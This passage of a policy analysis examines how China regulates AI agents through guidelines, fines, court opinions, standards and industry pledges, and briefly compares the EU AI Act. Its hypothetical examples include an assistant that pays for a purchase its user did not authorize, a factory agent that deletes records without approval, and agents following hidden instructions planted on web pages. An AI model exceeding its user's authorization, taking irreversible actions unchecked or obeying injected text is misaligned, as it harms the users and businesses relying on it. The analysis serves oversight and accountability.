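Misuse by third parties was also a problem, but officials were already dealing with it before the rule took effect. Ma and Zhang reported that on 26 June Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms. The developer MiniMax, for example, was removing agents that helped people gamble on sport. This may have made user-created agents less attractive to the companies, but it does not explain the choice of 15 July.

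The companies kept developing other products that fit the guidelines' definition far better than a role-playing character does. In November Xinhua listed Doubao Work and Qwen Office among the agent products launched in quick succession during the year, and described a Nubia phone on which Doubao's assistant orders a car after a single spoken request. If the guidelines had caused the July withdrawals, products like these would probably have been at risk first.

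### Effects without legal force

The guidelines still matter to companies because a policy document can direct officials and money towards a product, and officials have been working on agents since May. TMTPost reported that in July the CAC's party counterpart, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration issued opinions on internet resources that proposed exploring network infrastructure for connecting agents. This is close to item 4 of the guidelines. Item 32 concerns agents in city management, and 李 (2026) reported in *9部门联合部署“人工智能+城市治理”行动 “城市治理智能体”要来了* that nine ministries announced a plan in early December to build "urban governance agents" by 2030, with pilot cities and experimental bases.

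Local governments also offer funding. Alongside Beijing's ten measures on agents in October, a city official promised up to 30 million yuan (about 4.2 million US dollars) for eligible projects, such as installing computing power and upgrading software with AI, according to 科技日报. The city's service vouchers for small and medium-sized businesses can also cover qualifying new agent products. An official who controls such funds can ask applicants to show how their agents obtain users' authorization, and a developer who refuses risks losing the grant.

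It is hard to tell how much of this activity the guidelines caused. The reports on the July opinions, the December plan and Beijing's measures do not describe any of them as implementing the guidelines, and the AI Plus targets could have led to all three. There is better evidence of what officials emphasise. Xinhua's November article, which the CAC republished, described the guidelines as setting out 19 typical uses. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the January "implementation opinions" on AI in manufacturing as China's industrial policy for that field.

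Officials can also make parts of the guidelines legally binding by issuing other texts. For example, the health authorities could issue a departmental rule that lets an agent suggest a new dose of a medicine but allows only a doctor to approve it. The rule would settle where dose changes fall in item 6's scheme, and a hospital that ignored the limit would be breaking the rule. A mandatory national standard could have a similar effect, but the agent interconnection standards published by early July carry the prefix GB/Z, which marks technical guidance.

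Buyers can already make the guidelines' terms binding by writing them into contracts. For example, a state-owned bank could copy item 6 into a tender and require the supplier's agent to stop for approval before it moves money. The supplier would then have to comply under the contract, even though the guidelines themselves impose no legal duty.

### Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law

If an agent causes harm that a statute already covers, officials do not need the guidelines to impose a penalty. The most relevant example is the amended Cybersecurity Law. The legislature passed the amendments, the first to the 2017 law, on 28 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They added an article on AI, Article 20.

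Article 20 is in the chapter on support and promotion. According to AI Safety in China, it is a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. In that respect it resembles the guidelines, although it is part of a statute. Officials could not fine a company for breaching it, because it sets tasks only for the state, such as supporting the supply of data and computing power and promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity management.

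The fines attach to the law's general security duties, which apply to companies that run networks or provide services over them. Article 61 of the amended law sets these ranges for an ordinary operator that neglects its duties to protect its network:

- For the failure itself, officials order a correction, give a warning and may impose a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan.
- If the operator refuses to correct it, or the failure harms network security, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.
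- If the consequences are serious, such as a large data leak, the fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan.
- If they are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the fine is 2 million to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars).

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, face higher fines in the first two cases. Officials can also fine the managers and staff directly responsible, up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases. The upper ranges far exceed 100,000 yuan, the usual limit on fines set by a departmental rule.

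Suppose the company behind the Hangzhou shopping assistant neglected its security and an attacker used a malicious extension to steal many customers' payment details. The authorities could fine the company up to 2 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law. They would not need to cite items 8 and 9 of the guidelines, which describe this kind of weakness.

Article 61 is of little use if a secure assistant buys a cooker its user did not want, because nobody has broken into a network or leaked any data. An official would want to enforce a duty to ask before paying, but neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Anthropomorphic Measures' rules for companions contain that duty. The closest text is item 6, which carries no penalty.

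## Which agencies and courts enforce rules on agents

The guidelines only partly settle which agency should act on an agent's unwanted purchase. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT coordinate the work as a whole, and in sensitive sectors the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide together which uses to permit. To punish anyone, these agencies depend on the powers they already have, which are much stronger for some than for others.

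China has no single AI regulator. The draft law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create one and would require licences for high-risk AI, according to Legal 500. At present, a company that offers or uses an agent may have to deal with any of these bodies:

| Body | What it oversees | Can it fine a company or suspend a service? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and local cyberspace offices | Filing, security assessments, online content, labels, personal information | Yes, under the statutes on cybersecurity and personal information and the AI rules |
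| MIIT | Telecoms, industry, technical standards, AI ethics review | Yes, mainly under telecoms regulations |
| NDRC | Planning, investment, AI infrastructure | No comparable power over AI services |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition, consumer protection, defective products | Yes, under consumer and competition law |
| Ministry of Public Security | Fraud, hacking and other crime | Yes, under the Cybersecurity Law; police can also detain people |
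| Health and medical products regulators | Hospitals, medical devices | Yes, under health and medical device law |
| National Financial Regulatory Administration | Banks, insurers | Yes, over the institutions it supervises |

### What each agency can do about an agent

The CAC has the widest reach. It runs the filing system, can have apps removed from stores, and can suspend a generative AI service under the Interim Measures. Its larger fines come from statutes. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, and in serious cases the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Personal Information Protection Law may be more useful against agents because they have to read calendars, messages and payment details to do their work.

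MIIT both promotes the AI industry and regulates part of it. It licenses commercial internet services and led the ten departments that issued the trial measures on ethics review. It shares supervision of those reviews with the CAC and the science and health authorities. In April 2026 it began a pilot programme to set up ethics committees and local review centres in ten provinces and municipalities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Expert review could catch a dangerous design during development, while a fine would come after an accident. However, expert review covers highly autonomous systems only where safety or health is at risk, so a shopping assistant would probably not need it.

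The NDRC signed the guidelines, but it influences agents through plans, funding and control of foreign investment. Its order to unwind the sale of Manus was far harsher than a fine of 100,000 yuan. The order concerned who owned the company, and the NDRC could not use the same power against an agent that overspent.

SAMR did not sign the guidelines, although several of the problems they cover fall within its remit. It handles unreasonable price differences, misleading sales practices and unfair competition. In 2026 it published cases against businesses that had used the DeepSeek name without permission or advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version". Those cases were about how companies sold AI, and an agent that secretly favoured shops that paid a commission would raise a similar issue.

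SAMR also oversees recalls of defective cars and consumer goods, and item 11 of the guidelines lists product recall as a possible measure for sensitive sectors. There is a precedent for software recalls in the car industry. In February 2026 Nio announced a recall of more than 245,000 electric vehicles over a software issue, according to a headline in Yicai Global. Recalling an agent might mean a compulsory update that removes its access to payments until the developer fixes the fault.

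The police deal with people who use an agent to commit fraud or break into a computer. They will usually have little to investigate if an agent causes a loss that nobody intended.

Regulators of hospitals and banks supervise the organisation that uses an agent, whoever developed it. Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reported in July that financial regulators were drafting guidelines on AI for banks and insurers. The draft requirements included approval by an institution's risk control committee for high-risk uses, a ban on training with personal information, and filing external model deployments with the CAC. This arrangement, in which the financial regulator sets conditions and the CAC keeps the register, is probably close to what the three agencies have in mind for sensitive sectors. A bank has strong reasons to comply even with guidance, since the same regulator supervises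 the rest of its business.

For the Hangzhou shopping assistant, the responsible agency depends on what went wrong. The local cyberspace office would deal with a missing registration, SAMR with a hidden commission, and the police and the CAC with the theft of customers' payment details. If the assistant misreads a request and orders the wrong rice cooker, no agency has an obvious duty to act, but the buyer can complain to the local market regulator or go to court.

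### The campaign of April 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful uses of AI. According to Legal 500, the campaign targeted false and harmful content, as well as companies that had skipped mandatory filing, reviewed content poorly, mishandled training data or failed to label AI-generated content. In June the agency added a public platform for complaints about AI. Legal 500 takes the two steps as a sign that officials are moving from writing rules to enforcing them, and expects heavier penalties for failure to file.

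In June, Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of 14,000 agents. That is more than ten times the number of generative AI services that had completed filing nationwide by the end of October, so most of the agents were presumably characters or small tools that users had made on a few large platforms, rather than separate products.

These removals concerned what the agents displayed or what people used them for. Legal 500's list of the campaign's targets doesn't include agents that exceed their users' authorization. A person could use the June platform to report an unwanted purchase, and enough such reports might persuade the CAC to write a rule.

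### The Supreme People's Court on fault

Courts cannot refuse a case just because no rule mentions agents. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) gave them national guidance in its 24-article Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law.

Like the May guidelines, this document is a set of "opinions" and creates no new law. The court could have written a judicial interpretation, a more formal text, but those are meant to last for years and take a long time to draft, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) explains. The drafters consulted lower courts, government departments, companies and scholars, but not the general public. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, still considers the opinions to have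 significant practical authority. Judges who follow them are applying the Civil Code and other statutes, and can order a company to pay compensation.

Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default among the three kinds of liability for harm in Chinese law. Under ordinary fault, the injured person generally has to prove that the other side was at fault. Under presumed fault, the other side has to prove that it was not. Under no-fault liability, the other side can be liable even if it was not careless. Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a law provides for them, so someone harmed by an AI system will usually have to prove fault.

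Judges assessing fault are to consider the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, and how far its risks extend. They also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. When judging a user's fault, they consider how well the user could foresee and control the damage. The AI system itself is never held responsible.

With agents, these factors tend to point towards whoever set the permissions. The Suzhou factory let its purchasing agent delete supplier records without approval, when it could easily have required a person to check. If a small supplier lost its main customer because of a deletion, the factory would be easier to blame than the model's developer, who may not have known that the agent had access to the database. The supplier would still have to show that it had lost something the law protects, which is harder if it had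 no contract for further orders.

The shopping assistant case is different because the company designed the payment step and the user typed one sentence. A confirmation screen is cheap to build and technically simple, so leaving it out would count against the company. The company would have a better defence if the user had turned confirmation off after a clear warning.

Item 6 of the guidelines could matter here, even though it carries no penalty. A judge deciding what precautions were reasonable may well look at what three national agencies have asked for. A provider could hardly argue that nobody expected an agent to stay within its user's authorization. This is a prediction, since Article 3 does not tell judges to consult the guidelines.

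Zhao reports that the court chose ordinary fault to avoid burdening a young industry. But members of the judicial committee that reviewed the draft wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). Judges can serve both aims if they require a good deal of care and excuse the companies that take it.

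### Chatbot promises, robots and missing records

Two earlier cases show that a company's liability for false AI output can depend heavily on the facts. In the first, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court did not find the company liable. It held that an AI system has no legal personality and that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. The second case concerned false information from an AI search function, and a court held that a platform could not escape liability for defamation by blaming the AI.

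The ruling on the chatbot's promise is only a rough guide to how courts would treat purchases made by agents. The company in that case had set up a general question-and-answer service and had never asked it to make offers. But a person who tells an agent to buy a rice cooker for under 300 yuan wants it to place an order, and the shop has good reason to rely on that order. A court could accept that the agent has no will of its own and still hold the user to the purchase.

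The Hangzhou court also classed generative AI as a service rather than a product, which matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026), a commentary in Legal Daily, explains that the Supreme People's Court applies product liability to AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars. To decide whether such a product is defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has. A warehouse robot that injures a worker would therefore probably fall under product liability, and the shopping assistant under ordinary fault rules. A phone with a built-in agent is harder to classify, because the phone is a product but the agent may run as an online service.

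Article 7 sets out a separate procedure for generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The injured person notifies the provider and submits initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider becomes liable if it does not act promptly. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content is also liable. Si Yanli, a court official, defended the procedure by saying that providers cannot foresee every input or review every result, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

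This would work for a defamatory shop review that an assistant posted, since the company can take it down and stop the assistant from writing more. In urgent cases, a court can also order the provider to act before the harm becomes irreparable, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Neither procedure helps much after a single mistaken payment, because the money has gone by the time the user notices, and the claim concerns property rather than reputation or privacy.

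Proving fault is difficult when the other side has all the records. Under the opinions, if a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the opponent's account of what they contain. Beijing News' *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) suggests this rule may be as important as the rules on liability. In cases involving agents, the rule would give companies a reason to hand over their logs, including the steps that led to a payment. It is less clear how the rule would affect a company that kept no logs, because it has nothing to withhold. The guidelines set no minimum for logging, so a careless developer might be in a better position than one that recorded everything.

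A court may find that open-source developers are not liable if they gave away code modules for free and publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, might try to use this exemption if an attacker stole a user's passwords. But it appears among the provisions on intellectual property, so it may not cover such a claim. If it did, the user would have to bring the claim against others, such as the cloud platforms that offered one-click installation.

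The court also wants to work with regulators. Zhao lists the cyberspace, public security and market authorities, as well as prosecutors. Of the three agencies that wrote the guidelines, only the CAC is on that list.

### When an agent acts in another company's app

An agent that buys a ticket often works inside an app owned by another company, perhaps a rival. In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a Nubia phone. The assistant read the screen and tapped buttons as a person would, so it needed no special interface. It had its users' consent to act for them but not the consent of Tencent, the ByteDance competitor that owns WeChat. Within days users reported problems logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate the app.

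The leading precedent for requiring the app's permission is a 2016 judgment of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Maimai, a professional networking app, had collected information about users of the social network Weibo, including people without Maimai accounts. The court held that Maimai needed consent from the users for Weibo to share the data, then from Weibo, and then from the users again for Maimai to use it. Chinese lawyers call this triple authorization.

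That case differs considerably from a ticket purchase. Maimai was using data about people who had never dealt with it to build its own service, whereas a booking agent does only what its user could lawfully do by hand. The Yicai commentary against a general permission rule relies on the same point.

But platforms have interests besides limiting mass automated traffic. Their fraud checks test for automated behaviour, and an agent can resemble a thief who has taken over an account. The platform may also have to handle the complaint when an agent pays the wrong shop. Platforms lose advertising income when software reads the screen instead of a person, but that is a weaker reason for a veto, because a human customer may ignore the advertisements too.

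App companies and agent developers could each use the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, against the other. The law prohibits companies from improperly obtaining data that another company lawfully holds, for instance by bypassing technical protections. An app company could use this rule against an agent that evades its login checks. The law also prohibits maliciously making a product incompatible with another company's lawful product, which an agent's developer could use against an app that blocks the agent. SAMR can impose fines under this law and courts can award damages, so an agency has clear power to act in this dispute, unlike in the one over the rice cooker.

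Officials have not settled the question. MIIT's November notice treats app developers' consent as relevant but does not make it a legal requirement. The Zhejiang University draft's limits on blocking a rival's agent would help judges with the clearest cases of self-interest, but they would still have to decide when a security concern was genuine.

In the meantime, apps have the advantage because they can block an agent immediately, while its developer may need months to win a case. Alibaba is less vulnerable to this than most companies because it owns both the Qwen agent and some of China's largest shopping apps. A strict permission rule would favour companies like Alibaba over a small developer like the one in Hangzhou, whose assistant has to shop in other companies' apps.

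## Standards and industry pledges that followed the guidelines

Technical standards can set requirements for developers before an agent does harm, while courts and regulators mostly act afterward. Chinese committees and companies have produced many such documents since May. Only one planned national standard on agent security is mandatory, and its drafters have until late 2027 to finish it.

### TC260's plan for agent standards

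Before the guidelines, TC260 had already made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026, and that spring it published a 90-page report on the subject. According to AI Safety in China, the report maps 11 security threats across four things an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting), with countermeasures for each.

A shopping assistant could go wrong at any of the four. It might read a hidden instruction on a shop's page, plan the purchase badly, record its user's preferences incorrectly, or pay the wrong seller. The report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread through a system. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

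In a research report, TC260 proposed eight new standards and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first on the list. Others deal with testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agent applications by security. The report is not binding, but it is a fair guide to the standards the committee intends to write.

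### The July guide, stage by stage

On 1 July 2026, TC260 issued the final version of the practice guide it had drafted during the OpenClaw craze. According to Digital Policy Alert, the public consultation ran from 31 March to 15 April, so the draft was more than a month older than the guidelines.

A practice guide is advice and carries no penalties, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) describes the contents of this one as requirements. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says the guide is meant to help people and organisations use agents securely and comply with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

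In August Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a checklist based on the guide. Apart from items about Hong Kong's own privacy law, it includes these steps:

- **Assessment:** Choose an agent with built-in safeguards, look into recent developments in the project, and reject any agent with a significant and unreasonable security risk.
- **Preparation:** Download the installation files from an official source, check that nobody has altered them, choose a suitable language model, and decide how to deploy the agent and protect that setup.
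- **Deployment:** Avoid one-click installation scripts of unknown origin. Run the agent without administrator rights, limit the information and systems it can reach, check where plug-ins come from, turn on logging, and define high-risk operations in advance.
- **Use:** Back up important data, read the agent's long-term memory files by hand at regular intervals, withdraw sensitive permissions promptly, delete unused skills (add-ons that teach the agent a task), and act on security alerts.
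- **Suspension:** Stop using the agent before uninstalling it, export any data worth keeping, and clean up the environment it ran in.

At the last stage, MLex adds, all data should be securely erased.

The guide is meant for those who deploy and use agents, so it applies to the Suzhou factory, which the older AI rules mostly don't cover. The factory could classify deleting supplier records as a high-risk operation and have its software stop for approval first. If the agent still deleted the wrong record, the factory could restore it from a backup.

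But neither the checklist nor item 6 of the guidelines defines what counts as high-risk, so the factory, like every other user, has to decide for itself. In separate, more definite advice to Hong Kong organisations, the commissioner recommends that a person keep final control over high-risk, irreversible or unusual operations, such as permanently deleting personal data or sending it to a third party.

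### How agent identities work

The agent interconnection protocol named in item 3 was published in June as a national text, GB/Z 185-2026. Citing the state broadcaster, Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that it would create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Because the text is technical guidance, it does not require anyone to register an agent.

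The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes seven parts: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction, and the use of outside tools. (科技日报 counted eight documents, though it lists the same seven subjects.) An agent would get and use an identity roughly as follows:

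1. A registration service provider verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account for it, assigns a code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues credentials.
3. The agent's capabilities go into a registered description, which other agents can search.
4. Before two agents interact, each authenticates the other. The credentials and the result of this check determine what access they get.
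5. The identity can later be updated, suspended, reactivated or revoked.

If the Hangzhou shopping assistant wants to haggle with a shop's agent, an impostor without the shop's credentials should fail at the fourth step. The shop can also identify the individual assistant.

Verifying an agent's identity does not establish what its user wanted, such as whether an order should have been for one rice cooker or twenty. It also does not make the agent's messages safe, because a properly registered agent can pass on a hidden instruction picked up elsewhere.

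Suspending or revoking an agent's identity could become a practical sanction, but only if other parties refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid one. At present a shop may accept an unregistered agent. MIIT's explanation also leaves open who could order a suspension, and on what grounds. If a few large shopping and payment platforms required the codes for access, developers would have little choice but to register, whether or not the standard was mandatory.

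### Draft rules for dealings between agents

On 29 July, TC260 published a draft practice guide on the security of interactions among agents and between agents and outside tools, with comments due by 12 August. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists the guide's subjects as authentication, access control, secure communications, risk management, registration and discovery, and tool calling.

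One of the risks it addresses is "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false output becomes another's input. For example, a shop's agent might invent a safety certificate for a cooker, a shopping assistant might repeat the claim to its user, and a third agent that compares products might record it as fact. Authentication does not prevent this, because all three agents' identities are genuine.

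The draft does not appear to have been finalized by early December, since the last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline is the close of the consultation. Even a final version would only be advice to the companies that provide agents.

In October, DoNews republished an item from the business data company Tianyancha reporting that MIIT had also consulted on a batch of industry standards. The batch included standards for agent interfaces and for the security of applications using MCP, the protocol for calling tools. MIIT had seen no consensus around MCP in July, but its plan to secure the protocol suggests that officials expect Chinese developers to keep using it.

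### Two ways of grading agents

Item 11 of the guidelines sorts agents mainly by the field in which someone uses them. A draft national standard that TC260 published on 15 July would take more into account. It covers AI applications in general and, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), classifies them by three attributes:

- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
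- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- how capable and autonomous the system is

The developer or operator then estimates how likely a risk is and how much damage it would do, and assigns one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". If more than one level could apply, they use the strictest.

The Suzhou purchasing agent shows why the extra attributes matter. It spends up to 50,000 yuan and deletes records without asking anyone, which a grader who looked at the task and the degree of autonomy would have to count. Without those attributes, the agent could fall into item 11's lighter tier, because ordering boxes for a factory sounds like office work. The extra attributes would also make it easier to place an office agent that summarises patients' records, because its setting is healthcare even though its task is only to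 write text.

The draft provides a way to grade risks, but it is less clear what each grade would require, such as whether a "major" risk would call for a test, a filing or a human supervisor. The draft was not among the 29 mandatory standards planned in June, so it will probably become a recommended standard.

China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments and takes the long consultation as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication. Either way, the standard still seems to be a draft.

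An industry guide from June also has five levels, but they describe how well an agent is protected. Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote it with several partners for assistant-type agents. L1 means basic safeguards, L4 adds security across organisations, and L5 means defences against advanced, persistent attackers. A high level is therefore favourable in this guide but unfavourable in TC260's draft, and a buyer comparing two products could easily confuse the two scales.

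The voluntary industry guide requires isolated sessions and encrypted storage for an agent's memory, a gateway that controls calls to tools, and human review of high-risk operations. Stricter terms apply in three fields. Government data must stay within its own domain, financial transactions must be traceable from start to finish, and medical advice may not replace a licensed doctor. Assessors check documents and settings and try to break into the system.

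### The planned mandatory standard

On 27 June, seven weeks after the guidelines, the national standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), put "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications" first on a list of 29 planned mandatory standards, most of which concern machinery. The CAC is in charge of the agent standard, and TC260 will manage the work. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the emergency response team that warned about OpenClaw. The project is scheduled to take 18 months, until late December 2027.

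The planned standard may be the most important text to follow the guidelines, because nobody could lawfully supply a product or service that didn't meet it. It also goes further than item 3, which supports mandatory standards in only four fields, because it covers agents offered to the public in any field.

According to an article on Xinhua's website, the drafters are to turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that a laboratory can test, which would serve as a legal basis for supervision, market access and evaluation. The article lists leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and "deviation from intent" (意图偏离) as agent risks. The last is close to the case of the unwanted rice cooker. If the final text made assistants confirm a purchase before paying, officials would have a requirement to enforce, which they now lack.

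That is still a guess, since no draft seems to have come out yet. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* describes the July draft on interactions as echoing the project, so some of the same requirements may reappear in binding form. The standard would apparently not cover agents a company uses only in-house, so the Suzhou factory would again be excluded.

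The plan is the best evidence so far for the view that the guidelines are the start of a new branch of regulation. Within two months, officials had chosen not to leave agent security to advice and pledges.

### Framework 3.0 and the five-year plan

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the CAC's guidance, came out at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026. Two earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025. The preface describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that performs tasks, such as work assistants, personal assistants and agent phones. It warns that online risks are spreading into the physical world, and that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can predict or control.

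An appendix of about nine pages sets out a separate risk management framework for agents. The document also includes preventing loss of control among its five principles and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

None of this is mandatory. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Developers therefore have some reason to read the appendix closely.

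The central cyberspace commission's more recent informatization plan for 2026 to 2030 could change the filing system. It calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and human-like interaction services, as the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu noted in Legal Daily on 4 December. Item 11 mentions filing only as one possible measure for sensitive sectors. If the CAC carries out the plan, agents might get a filing procedure that covers which tools they can call and how much they can spend.

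### The July and November pledges

In item 13 the agencies encouraged industry associations and large companies to write their own rules, and two groups have done so. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). TechNode's report mentions no inspections or penalties. The Personal Information Protection Law already binds these companies and allows very large fines, so the pact adds rather little.

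The second, broader pledge is a "self-discipline convention" on the development of agents, which 20 organisations led by CAICT issued on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Ant Group and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, on trust, infrastructure for connecting agents, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and wider access.

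科技日报 reports that, under the security measure, the founders promise risk assessments, monitoring, and a cut-off that halts an agent when it behaves abnormally. They will also try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, and will share information about risks.

The wording on interoperability is more cautious. The founders pledge to lower barriers between agents in an "orderly" way, through negotiation between equals and with respect for each side's legitimate interests. Tencent and ByteDance, whose products clashed when the Doubao phone assistant tried to operate WeChat, could both accept this wording, because ByteDance can cite the pledge to lower barriers and Tencent can cite the respect for legitimate interests. Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, told the newspaper that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials, so the founders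 have not yet had to give up much.

The founders agreed to accept oversight from industry associations and the public. Neither account names a body that inspects them, a duty to publish results or a penalty for breaking the pledge. The public has little way to tell whether a company's cut-off works until an agent gets past it. CAICT's position under MIIT may give its requests some weight with companies that the ministry licenses, but it does not amount to enforcement.

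### Matching the texts to the guidelines

Item 3 names the interconnection protocol, which links that standard directly to the guidelines. The other texts cover the same subjects as particular items, and some would probably have appeared without the guidelines.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Closest items |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection standard, GB/Z 185-2026 | Published; technical guidance | 3 and 4 (protocol, digital identities) |
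| Deployment and use guide | Final; advice | 7, 8 and 9 (behavioral controls, security, supply chain) |
| Interaction security guide | Draft; advice | 4 and 8 (connections, security) |
| Classification of AI applications | Draft; probably recommended | 11 (tiered governance) |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Planned; mandatory | 3 and 8 (standards, security) |
| Industry guide with levels L1 to L5 | Published; voluntary | 12 and 13 (testing, self-regulation) |
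| Framework 3.0 | Published; not mandatory | 8 (security) |
| Personal data pledge | Signed; voluntary | 13 (self-regulation) |
| Wuzhen pledge | Signed; voluntary | 9 and 13 (shared warnings, self-regulation) |

By early December, there was no sign that officials had assigned decisions to the three classes in item 6. There was also no sign of rules for payments between agents (item 4) or of the credit evaluations in item 14.

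Officials had not published a list of the sensitive sectors in item 11 either, although there are early signs of what it will include. According to China Briefing, TC260 sought participants in July to draft AI security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The June industry guide singles out government, finance and healthcare. Both include finance and healthcare, so a bank or hospital can safely assume that the stricter tier will cover it. A school or delivery company has much less evidence for predicting whether it will be covered.

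Item 11 also mentions product recall, but there seems to be no procedure for it. The interconnection standard might supply part of one, because revoking a faulty agent's identity would cut it off from every service that checks credentials. However, a copy already installed on a laptop could still delete files there.

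## How the EU AI Act treats agents

The European Union regulates AI mainly through one binding law, the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before agents were a common product. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's heaviest duties. The EU has not passed a separate law on agents, so officials apply the AI Act to them.

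The Act also covers companies outside Europe if people in the EU use what their systems produce. A Chinese developer that sells its agent abroad, as the guidelines encourage, may therefore have to comply.

### Whether the Act names agents

The Act does not define an AI agent. The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to it, but only in a new annex of codes for the organisations that test high-risk systems. These organisations use the codes to state which technologies they are competent to assess, and the annex lists agentic AI as an example of an emerging technology. The code puts no duty on anyone who makes or uses an agent.

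The Act covers agents because they fit its definition of an "AI system". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives this definition as a machine-based system that can work with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". The agent that books a flight to Tokyo fits this well, since it reads a request and some web pages, works out which ticket to buy, and pays.

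The European Commission, the EU's executive body, takes the same view. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment, for instance by calling a tool. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems). It usually also has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its thinking on regulation "only preliminary".

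ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) shows that the Commission had published a version of this answer by 12 May 2026, four days after the guidelines came out in China. ("Brokers" is evidently a mistranslation of "agents".) A month earlier, Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) reported similar remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen added that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, was still assessing the new risks.

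Words like "typically" and "mainly" leave some doubt. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that Virkkunen's views prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The doubt seems narrow, because the Act's definition does not mention an interface, and software that turns a request into a purchase meets every part of it.

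The exemption for open-source software may matter more. The Act does not apply to free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. OpenClaw's developers might have few duties as a result, although an agent that talks with people could still fall under the transparency rules.

### Prohibitions, transparency and powerful models

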